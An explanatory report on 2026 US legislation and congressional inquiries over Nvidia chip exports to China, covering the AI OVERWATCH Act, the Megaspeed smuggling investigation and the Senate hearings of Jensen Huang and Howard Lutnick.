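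By summer, Banks was presenting the bill as support for Trump's policy. His office announced on July 14 that he had gotten it into the Senate's defense bill. According to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), his bill would continue for 18 months the administration's ban on exporting the most advanced chips. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would certify to Congress that a sale did not undermine American supply, break the rules on buyers and uses, or give unauthorized parties remote access.

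The January rule already requires exporters to certify much the same things. The July version would also require the government to vouch for them, which could be awkward for officials who had relied on what Nvidia told them. But Banks's summary of the main provisions did not include the cancellation of existing licenses or the test of relative processing power. If negotiators have removed both, Nvidia could keep its H200 licenses and might get new ones on similar terms.

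The announcement was also a little premature. A news article that Banks's office posted the next day, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), described the Senate defense bill as still in flux but expected to include all three chip bills. The House passed its own defense bill on July 22. That version also contained the SAVE America Act, an unrelated elections bill, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), so negotiators had other disputes to settle before the chip measures could become law.

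*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relies largely on Bloomberg, reports that Scott gave his consent on December 3, shortly before Huang's public hearing. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. The agreed version of AI OVERWATCH would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, which would include the H200. Leaders had not released the text by December 4, so it was unclear what would happen to existing licenses.

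Sponsors like to attach measures to the annual defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The GAIN AI Act was attached to the bill in 2025, but negotiators dropped it during the final talks. Nvidia was in a weaker position to defeat such a measure again in 2026. At the December 3 hearing, Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

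The other two bills would affect the H200 after delivery or not at all. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. That would help with the lack of inspections that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described to lawmakers, but it would not show who was using a chip remotely. On November 30 Nvidia announced its own partial version, which will require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can track processors for US government audits.

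The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines made by ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators softened the part on servicing so that a company could still maintain restricted machines in China with American permission. The act would not change any H200 license, but if it kept Chinese chip factories from expanding, the licenses would be worth more to Chinese companies.

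### The Megaspeed case

The inquiry that brought Republicans and Democrats together began with Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that was not one of the reported H200 buyers. The company has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to a letter from Warren and Coons published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). That is twice what Nvidia earned from the H200 and related chips in China in its third quarter. If many of Megaspeed's chips reached China, which nobody has proved, they could have added more computing power there than the licensed sales that Democrats opposed in May.

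The New York Times reported on October 29, 2026 that officials saw Jensen Huang as the target of a suspected Chinese intelligence operation. On November 6 it reported that China's main spy agency had recruited Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. Jensen Huang acknowledged a close personal relationship with her but told the Senate that he "never provided sensitive or confidential information to her." China denied involvement, and Trump said the FBI was investigating.

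The November 9 reports mattered more for export policy. The Times and Bloomberg wrote that Nvidia had intervened in the Commerce Department's investigation of whether Megaspeed was smuggling chips, and the Times said the department then halted the investigation. Warren and Coons more cautiously wrote that Commerce reportedly transferred the case to the Justice Department and that the investigation then changed, without specifying how. They mentioned August 2025 correspondence between Teter and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and a reported phone call in which Teter raised Singapore's detention of a Megaspeed executive.

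These contacts do not prove that Nvidia changed the outcome. Commerce needs the Justice Department to prosecute crimes, so a transfer could have been routine. It would seem less routine if officials dropped checks of Megaspeed's inventory because Nvidia had vouched for the company. The government holds most of the documents that would settle this.

To protect those documents, Warren and Coons wrote to Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and White House Chief of Staff Stephen Miller on November 11. They asked them to preserve all records on exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China and to confirm by November 17 that they had given the necessary orders. The request covered licensing decisions, Huang's conversations with Trump, the negotiations over the government's share of sales, and the inventory checks in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia.

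They also asked for a memorandum on the suspected spying operation, which senior officials reportedly received before Trump's trip to China in May. If that report is accurate, some administration officials knew about the suspicions by the time Huang joined Trump on Air Force One. The letter does not show whether Trump or Lutnick read the memorandum, or whether it discussed the H200.

Warren and Coons still could not compel an answer, just as Coons could not in the spring. But they wrote eight days after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027. They could expect to have subpoena power within two months, but it would be of little use if the records had been deleted. Federal law already required officials to keep many of those records, and a written request to preserve them would make it harder for officials to claim that a deletion was accidental.

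### Why Republicans joined in

Within two days of the letter, Scott asked Huang to testify on December 3 and Lutnick on December 10. He said "recent reports" raised serious concerns about national security. According to Pringle, Banks told Fox News that Lutnick had defied an order from Trump to keep high-end chips from Chinese buyers. Warren demanded that Lutnick and Kessler explain why they had left loopholes in the controls.

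Banks's version let a Republican blame the Commerce Department without blaming Trump. That worked for Blackwell chips that reached Chinese users through other countries, because Trump had excluded them from the H200 deal, but not for the H200, which he had agreed to sell. The parties had found some agreement on smuggling and foreign data centers, but they were still somewhat divided over the licenses that Chuck Schumer attacked in May.

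BIS acted on both of the shared concerns in November. It put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, according to *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026), and issued its rule requiring licenses for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

Before that rule, a Chinese company needed an American license to install H200s in Beijing but could rent better chips in Malaysia without one. Renting had let Chinese companies get around both the ban on Blackwell and Beijing's reluctance to import the H200. The new requirement does not change existing H200 licenses, and could make them more valuable to a company that loses its rented chips. BIS can withdraw the rule, which may be one reason Dave McCormick, a Republican on the Banking Committee, backed language on remote access for the defense bill.

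House Democrats are also investigating whether Lutnick's decisions on chip exports served the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial company that he headed before his sons took over, Stanciuc reports, citing CNBC. So far, they have not established that this happened.

### Huang's return and Lutnick's hearing

Huang testified as Nvidia's chief executive. He had resigned in November, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, served as interim chief executive until the company reinstated him on November 23. The Senate Banking Committee's notice for the December 3 hearing, *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*, lists him as president and chief executive.

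Mollman and Feldman report that Huang told senators Trump had called him twice while Huang was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about bringing him back. At the time, the government was still regulating Nvidia's exports and investigating the people around one of the company's largest Asian customers.

Two House committees questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1 and later published the transcript. At the public Senate hearing two days later, Huang said in his written statement that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it "believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. Teter's remarks about missing Blackwell chips suggest that Nvidia needed a good deal of evidence before it believed this about a buyer.

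Huang also announced internal changes, including a chief compliance officer and a board committee on national security and export controls. Ricketts was not satisfied and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members.

Lutnick was harder to bring before the committee. In early December he withdrew from the December 10 hearing and agreed instead to a private sworn interview on December 17. Republicans and Democrats objected. According to *How Lutnick went from "no" to "LFG" on Jensen Huang testimony* (Kight, 2026), Scott spoke to him several times on December 2, repeated the threat of a subpoena and called the White House. Within half an hour of the last call, Lutnick posted that he had "nothing to hide" and would appear in public.

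The December 17 session is therefore now a public hearing before the full committee. The committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear. Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on December 6 that something had gone "badly wrong" in the Commerce Department. A White House official said Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

Mollman expects senators to focus on why the department took so long to blacklist Megaspeed and whether Nvidia influenced its investigators. They could also raise the H200 again. Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" detailed licensing terms, but Teter has since said that he collected Chinese buyers' edits to a draft of those terms and presented the buyers' views to the government. Lutnick could tell the committee which edits, if any, his department accepted. If he does not, Democrats will be able to subpoena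 the drafts after they take control in January.
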